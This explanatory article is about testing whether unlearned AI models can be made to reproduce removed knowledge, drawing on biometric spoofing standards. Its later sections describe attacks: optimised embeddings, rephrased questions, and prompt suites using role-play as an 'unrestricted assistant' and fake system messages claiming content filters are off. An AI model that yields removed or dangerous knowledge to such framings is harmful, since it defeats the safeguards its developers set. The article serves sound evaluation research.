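# Testing whether unlearned AI models can be made to reproduce what was removed

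## What unlearning tries to remove, and how biometric spoofing tests work

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model's weights so that the model behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material, called the target. The target may be a fact, a person, a text, an artist's style or a skill. Developers usually check the result by asking the model about the target and seeing whether it still answers correctly. This check is weak because a model can fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another. Makers of fingerprint and face readers have a similar problem, because a reader that rejects one kind of fake finger may accept the next. They have an international standard for testing readers against fakes, and testers of unlearned models can borrow much of its method.

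### How a model holds knowledge, and why developers want some of it gone

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network processes huge amounts of text, and an algorithm slightly changes the weights to make the word that comes next in the text more probable. No one enters facts directly, but if the text often says that a certain novelist was born in Lisbon, the weights end up making "Lisbon" a likely continuation of a sentence about the novelist's birthplace. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises evaluations in which models recalled a good deal of such knowledge without access to outside sources.

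Models seem to store much of their knowledge in the feed-forward layers, which transform the internal representation of each word separately. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the evidence that these layers work as key-value stores, in which a pattern in the input acts as the key and the layer's response pushes the output towards the associated fact. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) still calls this a hypothesis, and *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) surveys work in which several components work together to recall one fact. The survey also gives a capacity of about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, or a little under two gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights.

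None of this identifies a specific entry that a developer could delete. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment in which editing randomly chosen regions of the weights worked as well as editing the regions that supposedly held the target knowledge.

Developers have several reasons to try anyway. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a model may have memorised some of it. Publishers object to models that reproduce their texts, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. Some knowledge is also dangerous. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for removing knowledge that could help someone build biological or cyber weapons. They argue that safety tuning, which teaches a model to refuse requests for this knowledge,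 leaves it available to anyone who gets round the refusal.

The most reliable way to remove material from a model would be to retrain it without that material, but this takes a lot of computation. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the processor time for retraining one image generator on filtered pictures at 150,000 hours. Unlearning is used as a substitute because it takes less computation.

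### The main families of methods

Most unlearning methods start with the original model, a forget set of examples that contains the target, and a retain set of examples that covers knowledge the model should keep. Ideally, the result would match a retain-only model, which is trained the same way but never on the forget set.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so the updates keep changing the model after the answer has gone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model soon produces gibberish on everything, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Many developers therefore add a term that rewards good performance on the retain set.

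**Preference-style losses** grew out of a technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhang and colleagues' method, NPO, uses only the worse answer, which here is the true answer to a forget-set question. It minimises (2/β) log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β), which cannot fall below zero. The current and original models assign that answer probabilities *p* and *p*₀, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent step by 2*p*^β/(*p*^β + *p*₀^β). With β at 1, this multiplier starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 once *p* is a tenth of *p*₀, so NPO scales the steps down more as the answer becomes less likely.

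Two later methods address weaknesses in NPO. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object to the comparison with *p*₀. They argue that NPO may keep lowering the probability of answers the original model had barely memorised, which need little unlearning, while doing too little to strongly memorised ones. Their method, SimNPO, drops the comparison and corrects for answer length instead. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that NPO never trains the model on what to say in place of the removed answer. Their method, AltPO, has the original model write several plausible false answers to each forget-set question (such as Porto or Genoa as the birthplace of the novelist born in Lisbon), then trains the model to prefer those to the true answer.

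**RMU**, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes a model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces and passes to the next. Li and colleagues, who first called their method CUT, trained the model to move its representations of dangerous text in a direction associated with being a novice, while keeping its representations of ordinary text largely unchanged. The usual version now moves the forget-set representations towards a random direction. On a 7-billion-weight model, the original version cut accuracy on four-choice biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by 1.5 points on average, but it fell much more in introductory virology and computer security.

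**Concept erasure** is the corresponding method for image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, with the prompt steering the result. Gandikota and colleagues use a frozen copy of the generator to make two noise predictions, one with the unwanted concept in the prompt and one with no prompt. The difference between the predictions is the direction in which the concept steers the image. They then train the generator to steer the image in the opposite direction whenever the concept appears in the prompt.

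Changing only the weights that carry the prompt's text into the image removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him, while other painters' styles survived. Changing the remaining weights instead weakened his style whether or not the prompt named him, along with parts of other painters' styles. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) moves the edit to the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers. If an erasure depends on a name, requests that avoid the name may get around it. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes attacks that learn a new input vector to stand for the erased concept.

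### Suppressing an answer and removing knowledge

A model can stop giving an answer while still retaining the knowledge behind it. Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by their designers' intent. Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to remove knowledge, while RMU and training on "I don't know" are meant only to suppress it. They argue that this intent predicts little about what a method actually does. Taken literally, for example, the gradient-ascent objective trains the model to make larger errors when forget-set material appears in the prompt, which encourages suppression.

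In one experiment in their survey, researchers compared an unlearned model's hidden representations of questions about invented authors. The questions came from the forget set, the retain set, and a set the model had never seen. Representations of the retained and never-seen questions stayed close together, while those of the forget-set questions formed a distant cluster. If the model had really lost the material, its representations of the forget-set questions should have resembled those of the never-seen ones.

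In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) looked for the answers themselves in the models' hidden representations. They trained a small decoder at each layer on part of the forget set and tested it on questions they had held back. One question asked in what year a television presenter had hosted a stag party. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004 and one unlearned with SimNPO answered 2000, but decoders attached three layers below the output produced the correct answer, 2005, for both. A decoder might learn some regularities of its own from the forget-set answers it is trained on, so the result is more convincing because the test questions were held back.

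They give a theoretical argument for how this can happen. A language model's last step turns the final hidden representation into a score for every word in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. If moving the representation in some direction adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities don't change. Information along that direction is therefore still fully present in the representation but has no effect on the output.

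*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, places most gradient-based methods at the lowest of its three levels of forgetting, where the target is absent only under standard prompting. Researchers do not fully agree on what the highest level would be. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets the goal of matching the predictions of a model trained only on the retained data. Refusing to answer, or giving the answer a very low probability, can miss that goal because the retained data may partly support the answer. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) discusses a stricter standard, "deep" unlearning, under which nobody should be able to infer the target from what remains. The two standards can conflict. Suppose the forget set contains a novelist's birthplace and the retain set contains an account of her baptism in the same town. A model trained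 only on the retain set might well infer the birthplace, which would fail the deep standard while meeting the first one perfectly.

### TOFU and its Forget Quality score

Comparing unlearning methods requires a target whose sources are all known. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created one by having GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers for each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, then tested unlearning on 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people, with 40, 200 or 400 questions). Since the authors do not exist, no earlier training text mentions them, and producing a retain-only model takes only another round of fine-tuning. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for the field.

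Maini and colleagues' main measure of forgetting starts from a Truth Ratio for each question. For example, one of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. For a question about her genre, they take a reworded version of the true answer and several false versions, such as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance". They adjust the probabilities for length, then divide the average probability of the false versions by the probability of the true one. If the false versions averaged 0.06 and the true one had 0.6, the ratio would be 0.1, a sign that the model still favours the true answer.

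**Forget Quality** then compares the unlearned model's Truth Ratios over the whole forget set with those of a retain-only model. The score is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A high value means the test did not detect a difference between the two models, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as success. None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried produced a usable model that passed.

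A pass means that the test detected no difference, which does not mean there is none, and with only 40 questions the test has little power. Mekala and colleagues report that a model with no unlearning scored about 10⁻²⁰ on the 10% split but about 10⁻⁴ on the 1% split. The score also depends on sentences written in advance and does not take into account what the model writes. On the 10% split, NPO passed comfortably with a Forget Quality of 0.68, although an AI judge found only 20% of its answers to forget-set questions sensible. AltPO scored 0.74, with 86% of its answers judged sensible.

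*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested the Truth Ratio. The measure almost perfectly separated models that had trained on the forget set from models that had not, scoring 0.947 out of 1. It scored only 0.234 on another test, which gave unlearned models one more pass over the forget set and checked whether the Truth Ratio then moved as it did for a retain-only model.

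It is also unclear how far results on TOFU carry over to real targets. Models learn TOFU's facts late, during brief fine-tuning, whereas they usually learn a real person's details during the long first phase of training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that, in models that handle both images and text, unlearning removed knowledge from the first phase more slowly than knowledge from fine-tuning.

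### Presentation attacks and the laboratories that test for them

A presentation attack is an attempt to interfere with a biometric system by presenting something to its sensor. In a classic example, which *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024) dates to 1999, the attacker can copy a fingerprint without its owner's knowledge. The attacker lifts the print from a drinking glass with iron powder and tape, scans it, repairs the broken ridges and prints the inverted image on transparent film. The attacker then uses the film to etch the pattern into a circuit board, which serves as a mould for a fake finger.

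The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 30107, has four parts:

- Part 1, the framework, sets out the vocabulary and the types of attack.
- Part 2 deals with data formats.
- Part 3 covers testing and reporting.
- Part 4 adapts the tests to mobile devices.

Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) matters most for unlearning. A laboratory following it first decides whether to test the detection component alone, the capture device or the whole system, and then makes fakes. All fakes made by the same method from different people's fingers form a species, and testers often call the method a recipe. The laboratory presents each species to the sensor many times, improves the promising fakes, and also runs bona fide presentations, in which people use the system normally. It reports error rates separately for each species and takes into account the effort a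 successful attack needs.

Separate reporting is needed because nobody can list all the possible fakes, a problem that ordinary accuracy testing doesn't have. Material, thickness, moisture, temperature and age all affect whether a fake finger works, and ISO/IEC estimates that current materials alone allow tens of thousands of species of fake. A representative sample may not exist, and results for one set of fakes do not carry over to the next. A success therefore proves that an attack can work, but repeated failures are evidence only about the species tested. There are at least as many ways to ask a language model a question as there are species of fake.

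### Carrying the terms over

ISO/IEC 30107 concerns biometric sensors and does not mention unlearning. The pairing below is an analogy drawn here.

| Biometric test | Unlearning test |
|---|---|
| Fake finger | Attack input: a prompt meant to draw out the target |
| Recipe for making fakes | Rule for making prompts, such as "reword the question" |
| Species: all fakes from one recipe | Attack species: all prompts from one rule |
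| Genuine user's bona fide presentation | Bona fide query: an ordinary question the model should answer |
| The system accepts the fake | The output contains the target |

The analogy has one main flaw. Busch gives the standard's definition of detection as telling bona fide presentations from attacks, and a good fingerprint reader does this by accepting the owner's finger and rejecting a copy. An unlearned model doesn't need to make this distinction. Neither an attacker nor a curious reader asking in good faith should be able to learn from it what Carmen Montenegro writes, so bona fide queries have to be about other things. Telling queries apart would even count against the model, because if it fails to answer a question in its familiar wording but answers a rewording, the knowledge is still there.

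## Stating the claim under test and choosing the models to compare

A developer who says a model has unlearned something may be making any of three claims. Suppose the developer has tried to remove the details of the novelist born in Lisbon. The *ordinary-use claim* is that the model does not give her birthplace when someone asks for it normally. The *resistance claim* is that no input an attacker could find within a stated effort makes the model reveal it. The *removal claim* is that the weights no longer contain her birthplace.

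Ordinary questions are enough to test the ordinary-use claim. Testing the resistance claim requires attack inputs. One successful attack refutes that claim, but failed attacks are evidence only about the kinds of attack tried, as in tests with fake fingers. The developer has to state how much effort the claim covers, because someone who collected thousands of guesses would eventually see "Lisbon" whatever the model knew. Attack inputs can provide evidence against the removal claim but cannot establish it. Testers can look further by training decoders on the hidden representations, as Reisizadeh and colleagues did, or by fine-tuning the unlearned model.

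A model that resists attempts to make it reproduce the removed material will also behave well in ordinary use, because asking an ordinary question takes almost no effort. Removing the material does not guarantee this resistance, since a model can produce material that was never in its training data.

### Whether suppressing the output is enough

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of training data from suppressing content in outputs, and argue that neither can replace the other. If a developer deleted every record of a phone number and retrained, the new model might still generate the number from what it had learned about phone numbers in general. CommonCanvas, an image generator, can draw Mickey Mouse on request even though its training data included no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him, only personal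 photographs that happened to show him. Suppression leaves the information in the weights, where it may surface later. Bogen and colleagues argue that the right goal depends on the purpose. A law that requires the deletion of training data would probably demand more than suppression, but other laws might not.

Ren and colleagues accept suppression for many commercial uses, provided the model no longer reproduces the target under expected conditions. This defends the ordinary-use claim, but an attacker has no reason to keep to the conditions the developer expected.

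Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for making a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They describe a developer who trains a model on another company's machine-written mathematical reasoning without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn it. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still be better at mathematics from having trained on it. Asking the original questions would not reveal this, but comparing the model with one that never had the data would. Yoon and colleagues agree that withholding the answer is often sufficient when the goal is only to control outputs, but they object to calling it unlearning.

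In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue against using the retrained model as the standard. They propose two guarantees instead: acceptable outputs on retained material at a rate of at least 1 − α, and unacceptable outputs on forget-set material at a rate of at least β, where "unacceptable" means that the model fails to give what it should have forgotten. A developer might certify, for example, that a system emits a user's private information at most 1% of the time.

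They have three complaints about the retrained standard:

- Closeness in weights does not ensure closeness in behaviour. Flipping the signs of some first-layer weights, a change of at most 2% overall, altered 34% of the predictions of ResNet-50, an image classifier.
- A developer can forge a training record which appears to show that certain data played no part.
- The retrained model may misbehave too. When they retrained an image classifier without the forget set, its accuracy on those images fell from 84% to 33%. However, they also had the classifier give a set of plausible labels for each image, and the sets still contained the right label about as often as before.

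The complaint about weights does not apply to Yoon and colleagues' definition, which allows testers to measure closeness in behaviour instead. Forgery matters less when testers train the comparison model themselves. The complaint about misbehaviour is more serious, but Yoon and colleagues answer that if authorised data support the forbidden output, a correctly unlearned model should be able to produce it. People still want unlearning for different purposes. Someone who wants her phone number never to appear will not care where the model got it, while a company whose data another developer used without permission may care mostly about the source.

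The output guarantees usually assume that queries in use resemble the queries used for calibration. Alkhatib and colleagues concede that adversarial probing can break this assumption, although they think statistical methods designed for data that shifts can manage the problem. Without such methods, the guarantees support the ordinary-use claim but not the resistance claim.

To address both resistance and removal, a tester can report how often an attack draws out the target and how much more often it does so than on a model that never had the target. The first figure bears on resistance and the second on removal.

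### Where an attacker can reach the model

Software splits typed text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. If the vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, someone typing a prompt can only submit sequences of those embeddings. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can skip the lookup and feed in any numbers, including ones that match no token. They can also read the hidden representations or change the weights.

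Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, group attacks by the access each one requires. Anyone can attack through an application's text box, but they expect attacks on a model's internals or training data to come more often from insiders or state agencies. That expectation fits models whose developers keep the weights private, but once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware has access to the model's internals.

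Biometric testers make a similar distinction. ISO/IEC 30107 covers only presentation attacks, known as type 1. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a draft that the French standards body AFNOR put forward for a vote, covers type 2, or injection attacks. A laboratory could therefore conform to the draft without testing any presentation attacks. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the sample after the sensor has captured it and before the system extracts its features, for instance by installing a virtual webcam that feeds a deepfake video into a remote identity check. This requires partial control over the device and is easier on a computer than on a phone.

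The table below extends the earlier analogy to points of access.

| Point of access | Who has it | Biometric counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Any user | Presentation attack (type 1) |
| Embeddings | Anyone who can run the model and set its inputs directly | Injection attack (type 2) |
| Weights | Anyone who holds a copy | Tampering with the system itself, which neither document covers |

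Results from one row should not be presented as results for another. A successful embedding attack is not evidence that users of a hosted chatbot could get the same answer by typing. A model that resists typed prompts may still fail once its developer releases the weights.

### Running each attack on a retain-only model

An attack input has to be closely related to the target, so it may supply the answer itself. Suppose a tester asks where a novelist who "grew up by the Tagus in Portugal's capital" was probably born. A model that had not been trained on her name would still say Lisbon. The tester therefore has to run every attack on a retain-only model as well, with the same prompts, settings and number of attempts. Any correct answers from that model must come from the prompt, the retained data or luck.

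A model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the facts being tested. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a small model on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, then tested it on questions they had held back. The model was older than TOFU, so it could not have seen these authors before, yet training significantly improved its accuracy on the held-back questions. They conclude that the questions contain regularities a model can exploit. A tester who used 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, as the baseline would mistake some of this improvement for recovered knowledge.

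Adaptive search builds each new input from the model's responses to earlier ones. Prompts tuned this way to the unlearned model will tend to do worse on any other model, so reusing them makes the retain-only score too low. The tester should instead run a fresh search on each model with the same budget.

The comparison fits into one number. Call the share of a species' attack inputs that draw out the target its recovery rate, and let *u*, *r* and *o* be the recovery rates for the unlearned, retain-only and original models. Normalised recovery, a measure defined here and not taken from a standard, is

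*R* = (*u* − *r*) / (*o* − *r*).

A value of 0 means the attack gets no more from the unlearned model than from one that never had the target, and 1 means it gets as much as it did before unlearning.

Suppose reworded questions about the novelist succeed 90% of the time on the original model, 10% on the retain-only model and 30% on the unlearned one. Normalised recovery is 20/80, or 0.25. A second type of question adds strong hints, and the success rates are 95%, 70% and 75%. The unlearned model's raw rate of 75% looks far worse than 30%, but normalised recovery is only 5/25, or 0.20, because the hints let even the retain-only model succeed 70% of the time.

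The ratio is unreliable when *o* and *r* are close. If the original model succeeds 62% of the time and the retain-only model 58%, a rise in the unlearned model's rate from 60% to 64% moves *R* from 0.5 to 1.5. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 5 points for each rate and about 7 for the difference between two independent rates, so the 4-point gap in the denominator could be noise. The ratio is undefined when *o* equals *r*, and when *o* is below *r*, its sign flips and it has no useful meaning. In all of these cases, the species does not separate a model that has the target from one that does not, so the tester should replace it or report only the raw rates.

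Values of *R* outside the range from 0 to 1 can be informative if the denominator is sound. A negative value means that the unlearned model gives the answer less often than a model that never had the target. The cause may be general damage or a conspicuous refusal. Alkhatib and colleagues warn that giving every forget-set question the same fixed response would let an outsider identify those questions. A value above 1 can arise when unlearning disrupts refusals that safety tuning had produced in the original model. The three raw rates should always accompany *R*, because the ratio alone does not distinguish these cases.

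### Attacks that put the answer in

The control matters most for attacks on embeddings. *Who's Harry Potter?*, an early unlearning project, tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) reports that the original model answered 34.5% of a set of questions about the books and the unlearned model answered 3.6%. Optimising embeddings and sampling many responses raised the unlearned model's cumulative success rate to 38.2%. It is surprising that the unlearned model outscored the original, but part of the reason is that the original had only one attempt at each question.

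Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested what such attacks measure. They appended a few adjustable embeddings to each TOFU question and optimised them for up to 3,000 steps to make the correct answer more probable. If that failed, they doubled the number of embeddings, up to 16. They attacked models that had learned TOFU, models that had unlearned it by seven methods, and the base models, which had never been trained on it.

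The attack worked about equally well on all the models. For Llama 2, it needed an average of 3.07 embeddings for the base model, 2.95 for the model trained on TOFU, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for the unlearned ones. None of the differences was statistically significant. The numbers varied widely between questions, so the test might have missed a small difference, but a second experiment leaves little doubt that the attack can produce text a model never learned. Chen and colleagues made the models produce strings of random characters that could not have been in any training data. One embedding was enough for 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400.

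The attack succeeded because the optimiser was given the target text. It searched for an embedding that made that text more probable, and an embedding can take so many values that one nearly always works. This was in effect a small amount of training, with the result stored in the input instead of the weights. Without a control, an auditor would have concluded that all seven unlearning methods had failed, and would have said the same of a model that had never learned the text.

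*Soft Prompt Threats* reports a success rate of 28.6% when embeddings optimised on some questions were tested on others, compared with 30.9% on the questions used for optimisation. The optimiser never had the answers to the new questions, so it could not have stored them one by one. Testing optimised embeddings on held-out questions therefore gives better evidence, but a retain-only model is still needed to show how much of the success depends on the target.

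Optimised text can also carry answers into a model, though it has less room for them. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier attack that placed 100 optimised tokens before multiple-choice biosecurity questions and reached nearly 55% accuracy. Each token is chosen from about 32,000, so the prefix can carry about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right option for 55% of roughly 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits. This shows only that the answers would fit. The attackers optimised the prefix on fewer than ten questions, so the optimisation had no direct access to the other answers.

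A second experiment by Feng and colleagues is more direct. They overtrained a small model on the test questions and used seven of those questions to optimise a prefix on it. They then added the prefix to the questions they gave the ordinary version of the same model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, which they attributed to knowledge injected by the prefix. But the ordinary model may already have known some of the answers, and the prefix may have helped it express them. Testing the prefix on a model known to lack the material would have shown which explanation was right.

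Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* that a valid attack may change what a model does but must not change the knowledge stored in it. They therefore give more weight to crafted prompts and decoders than to fine-tuning on the target. The rule is sound but too narrow if it covers only the weights, because the attack by Chen and colleagues supplied the answers without changing the weights. Decoders could also supply the answers, especially those of Wang and colleagues, who trained them on all of TOFU, including the forget set.

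*Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of how small networks suppress features, counts an increase in an output as recovery only if the increase separates inputs that contain the feature from inputs that do not. For the novelist, a prompt that makes the model give "Lisbon" as the birthplace should not also make it give "Lisbon" for a dozen other writers.

### When no retain-only model exists

Training the control takes little compute in TOFU, but for most real targets it would mean retraining a modern language model, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls computationally infeasible. Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available substitute and stating what it fails to approximate. They suggest a smaller retraining study, a checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training, or, if the target was introduced during fine-tuning, rerunning only that stage.

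Each substitute biases normalised recovery, often in a direction the tester can predict. A smaller model or an early checkpoint is usually worse at drawing inferences from hints, so *r* comes out too low and recovery looks too high. A checkpoint that already contains the target has the opposite effect. In image classification, *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) restored supposedly unlearned classes even in models retrained without them, because the retraining had started from a pretrained checkpoint that already held the relevant features.

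Testers can also use decoys, which are invented facts of the same kind as the target that were in no model's training data. If an attack draws out a false birthplace for a nonexistent novelist as readily as the true one for the real target, the attack is supplying the answers. Chen and colleagues used random strings in this way. Decoys need no extra model, but they cannot show how much a model could infer about the target from the training data that was not removed.

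Even a true retain-only model is just one of many possible retain-only models. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that models trained on the same data in different orders diverged within a few steps of unlearning. An unlearning method that ignores this order therefore cannot guarantee a match with the retrained model. If the budget allows, testers should train several retain-only models and check whether the unlearned model falls within their spread.

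### Choices to fix before testing

A tester who settles the details after seeing the results can choose the ones that flatter the model, or the ones that embarrass it. These choices should be on paper first:

- **The claim:** ordinary use, resistance or removal.
- **The target and its edges.** Yoon and colleagues note that "forget Stephen King" could cover his biography, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations.
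- **The models:** the original, the unlearned and the retain-only model or its substitute, with a record of how each was trained.
- **The point of access:** typed text, embeddings or weights.
- **The attack species and the effort allowed for each,** including the number of attempts per question and whether each search starts afresh on every model.
- **The information an attack may carry.** Feng and colleagues call this an "injection budget". The plan should also list the questions used for tuning, so that the tester can score the attack on others.
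- **The form of the answer.** In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, the same attack scored 53.9% when they took the model's most probable option letter and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out.
- **The judge,** meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an output contains the target, and the criterion it applies.
- **The number of prompts, and the smallest gap between *o* and *r*** at which the tester will report normalised recovery.

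## Perturbed inputs: asking for the target in other words

The simplest attack on an unlearned model is to ask again in other words. This can work because unlearning methods train on a limited set of wordings, and Maini and colleagues warned that unlearning might change a model's outputs only around a particular query. When they had GPT-4 write TOFU's questions, they told it to put the author's full name in each one. A model can learn to stop answering such questions by reacting to the name alone, and the forget set does not penalise it for still answering when a question describes the author instead.

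### Leaving out the name

In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rephrase the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% split. It wrote five more general versions of each question, without the author's name, exact dates or places. One original question asks what the father of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa did for a living. After unlearning with RMU, a Llama model with 8 billion weights answered this question with gibberish. But when they asked about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", it correctly replied that he was a civil engineer.

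GPT-4o also judged the responses, counting one as a leak only if it matched details of the true answer that nobody could plausibly guess from the question. Kim and colleagues also put both kinds of question to the original model and a retain-only model, so normalised recovery, *R*, can be calculated directly from their leak rates.

| Model | Leaks, author named | *R* | Leaks, name left out | *R* |
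|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.25% | 1 | 15.60% | 1 |
| Retain-only | 23.75% | 0 | 3.60% | 0 |
| RMU | 4.00% | −0.27 | 14.55% | 0.91 |
| NPO | 8.50% | −0.20 | 3.15% | −0.04 |

RMU's rate of 14.55% is close to the original model's 15.60% on the same questions, which was low because many of the descriptions fit several authors. Asked what job the father of a 2002 award-winning author had, for example, the original model answered "roofer", while the author in question was a paramedic's son. The questions therefore recovered about nine-tenths as much from the RMU model as from the original. Kim and colleagues also tested ECO, a filter that detects sensitive prompts and corrupts them without changing the model's weights. It leaked 12.75% when the questions included names and 13.85% when they did not, so on this test RMU behaved much like a filter that recognises names.

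NPO leaked no more than the retain-only model did. However, its score on questions about the retained authors fell from 0.995 to 0.486, while RMU still scored 0.991. Some of NPO's resistance may therefore come from damage to the model.

### Five species to include

An evaluator can turn each forget-set question into at least five kinds of attack input. No standard defines these kinds, and the grouping below is one workable choice.

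| Species | Example for the novelist born in Lisbon | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Which city does she come from?", with her name or with a description of her | A vague description may fit several people |
| Changed framing | The same question inside a quiz, a role or an imaginary scene | The added text may contain hints |
| Changed answer format | A choice of four cities, a table or a line of verse | Listed options supply the answer, so even a guess may succeed |
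| Translation | The question in Portuguese | The judge may miss a correct answer in another language |
| Spelling or token noise | A misspelt name, a few random tokens or irrelevant text before the question | Heavy noise can make the question unreadable for any model |

Kim and colleagues' results are a good reason to report paraphrases with the name separately from those without it. It also helps to change one thing at a time, because a tester who both translates a question and frames it as role-play can't tell which change led to a success.

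There is less evidence about noise than about other kinds of perturbation. Wang and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in their test texts with random ones and found that this disturbed measures of unlearning less than fine-tuning or decoders did. But they also scored the models against the noisy texts, so their experiment tested the stability of the measures and does not show whether a misspelt question gets an answer.

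### Eight ways of asking about two invented authors

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of changed wording and framing in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on all of TOFU, then applied four methods that edit the weights: NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU. The forget set was the 1% split, which has 40 questions about two authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti and Nikolai Abilov. Forget Quality was 0.919 for NPO and AltPO, 0.999 for SimNPO and 0.765 for RMU, all far above the usual pass mark of 0.05.

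They then attacked each model with eight suites of prompts. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed, using a search loop from *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026). A third model, which they had trained on TOFU as a judge, scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The table gives the success rates in per cent and describes each suite based on the prompts they print.

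| Suite | What the prompt does | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Asks for a full answer based on training data | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical | Sets the question in a world where all information is free | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | Asks about the possible answers | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Structured reasoning | Asks for the key points | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
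| Role-play | Casts the model as an unrestricted assistant | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Completion | Presents the answer as a gap in an encyclopedia | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Authority | Presents the question as academic research | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| System injection | Adds a fake system message, for example that content filters are off | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Average | | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

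The "unprotected base model" averaged 87.5%, so on these figures a model with an almost perfect Forget Quality revealed nearly as much as one with no protection.

Small differences in the table mean little. Each cell rests on 40 questions, so one question moves the rate by 2.5 points, and the standard error of a rate near 80% is about 6 points. The multiple-choice rates are low enough to need explaining, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that a constrained answer format may make recovery harder. But the one multiple-choice prompt they print contains no choices, only a request for a neutral summary of the possible answers. If revision changed other prompts in the same way, the suite no longer tests the multiple-choice format.

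The direct suite's prompts hardly change the question, yet they succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. The bigger problem is that Gupta and colleagues do not report how the judge scored responses to the plain questions, so readers can't tell how much the rewording added. Forget Quality can't show this either, because it doesn't measure what the model writes. Rybak and colleagues used a stricter judge, which did not count even scores near 0.80 as leaks. They found leak rates of 0% to 4.75% on plain TOFU questions and 8.25% to 60% after their search. This is better evidence that a search can recover answers that plain questions miss, though they used a smaller model and a larger forget set.

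### How much a model could have guessed

Gupta and colleagues illustrate their finding with a question about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Given an authority prompt, the SimNPO model correctly answered Kuwait City. But "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti", so a model never trained on TOFU might well give the same answer. The problem extends to other authors in TOFU, because Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent each name to suit the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth.

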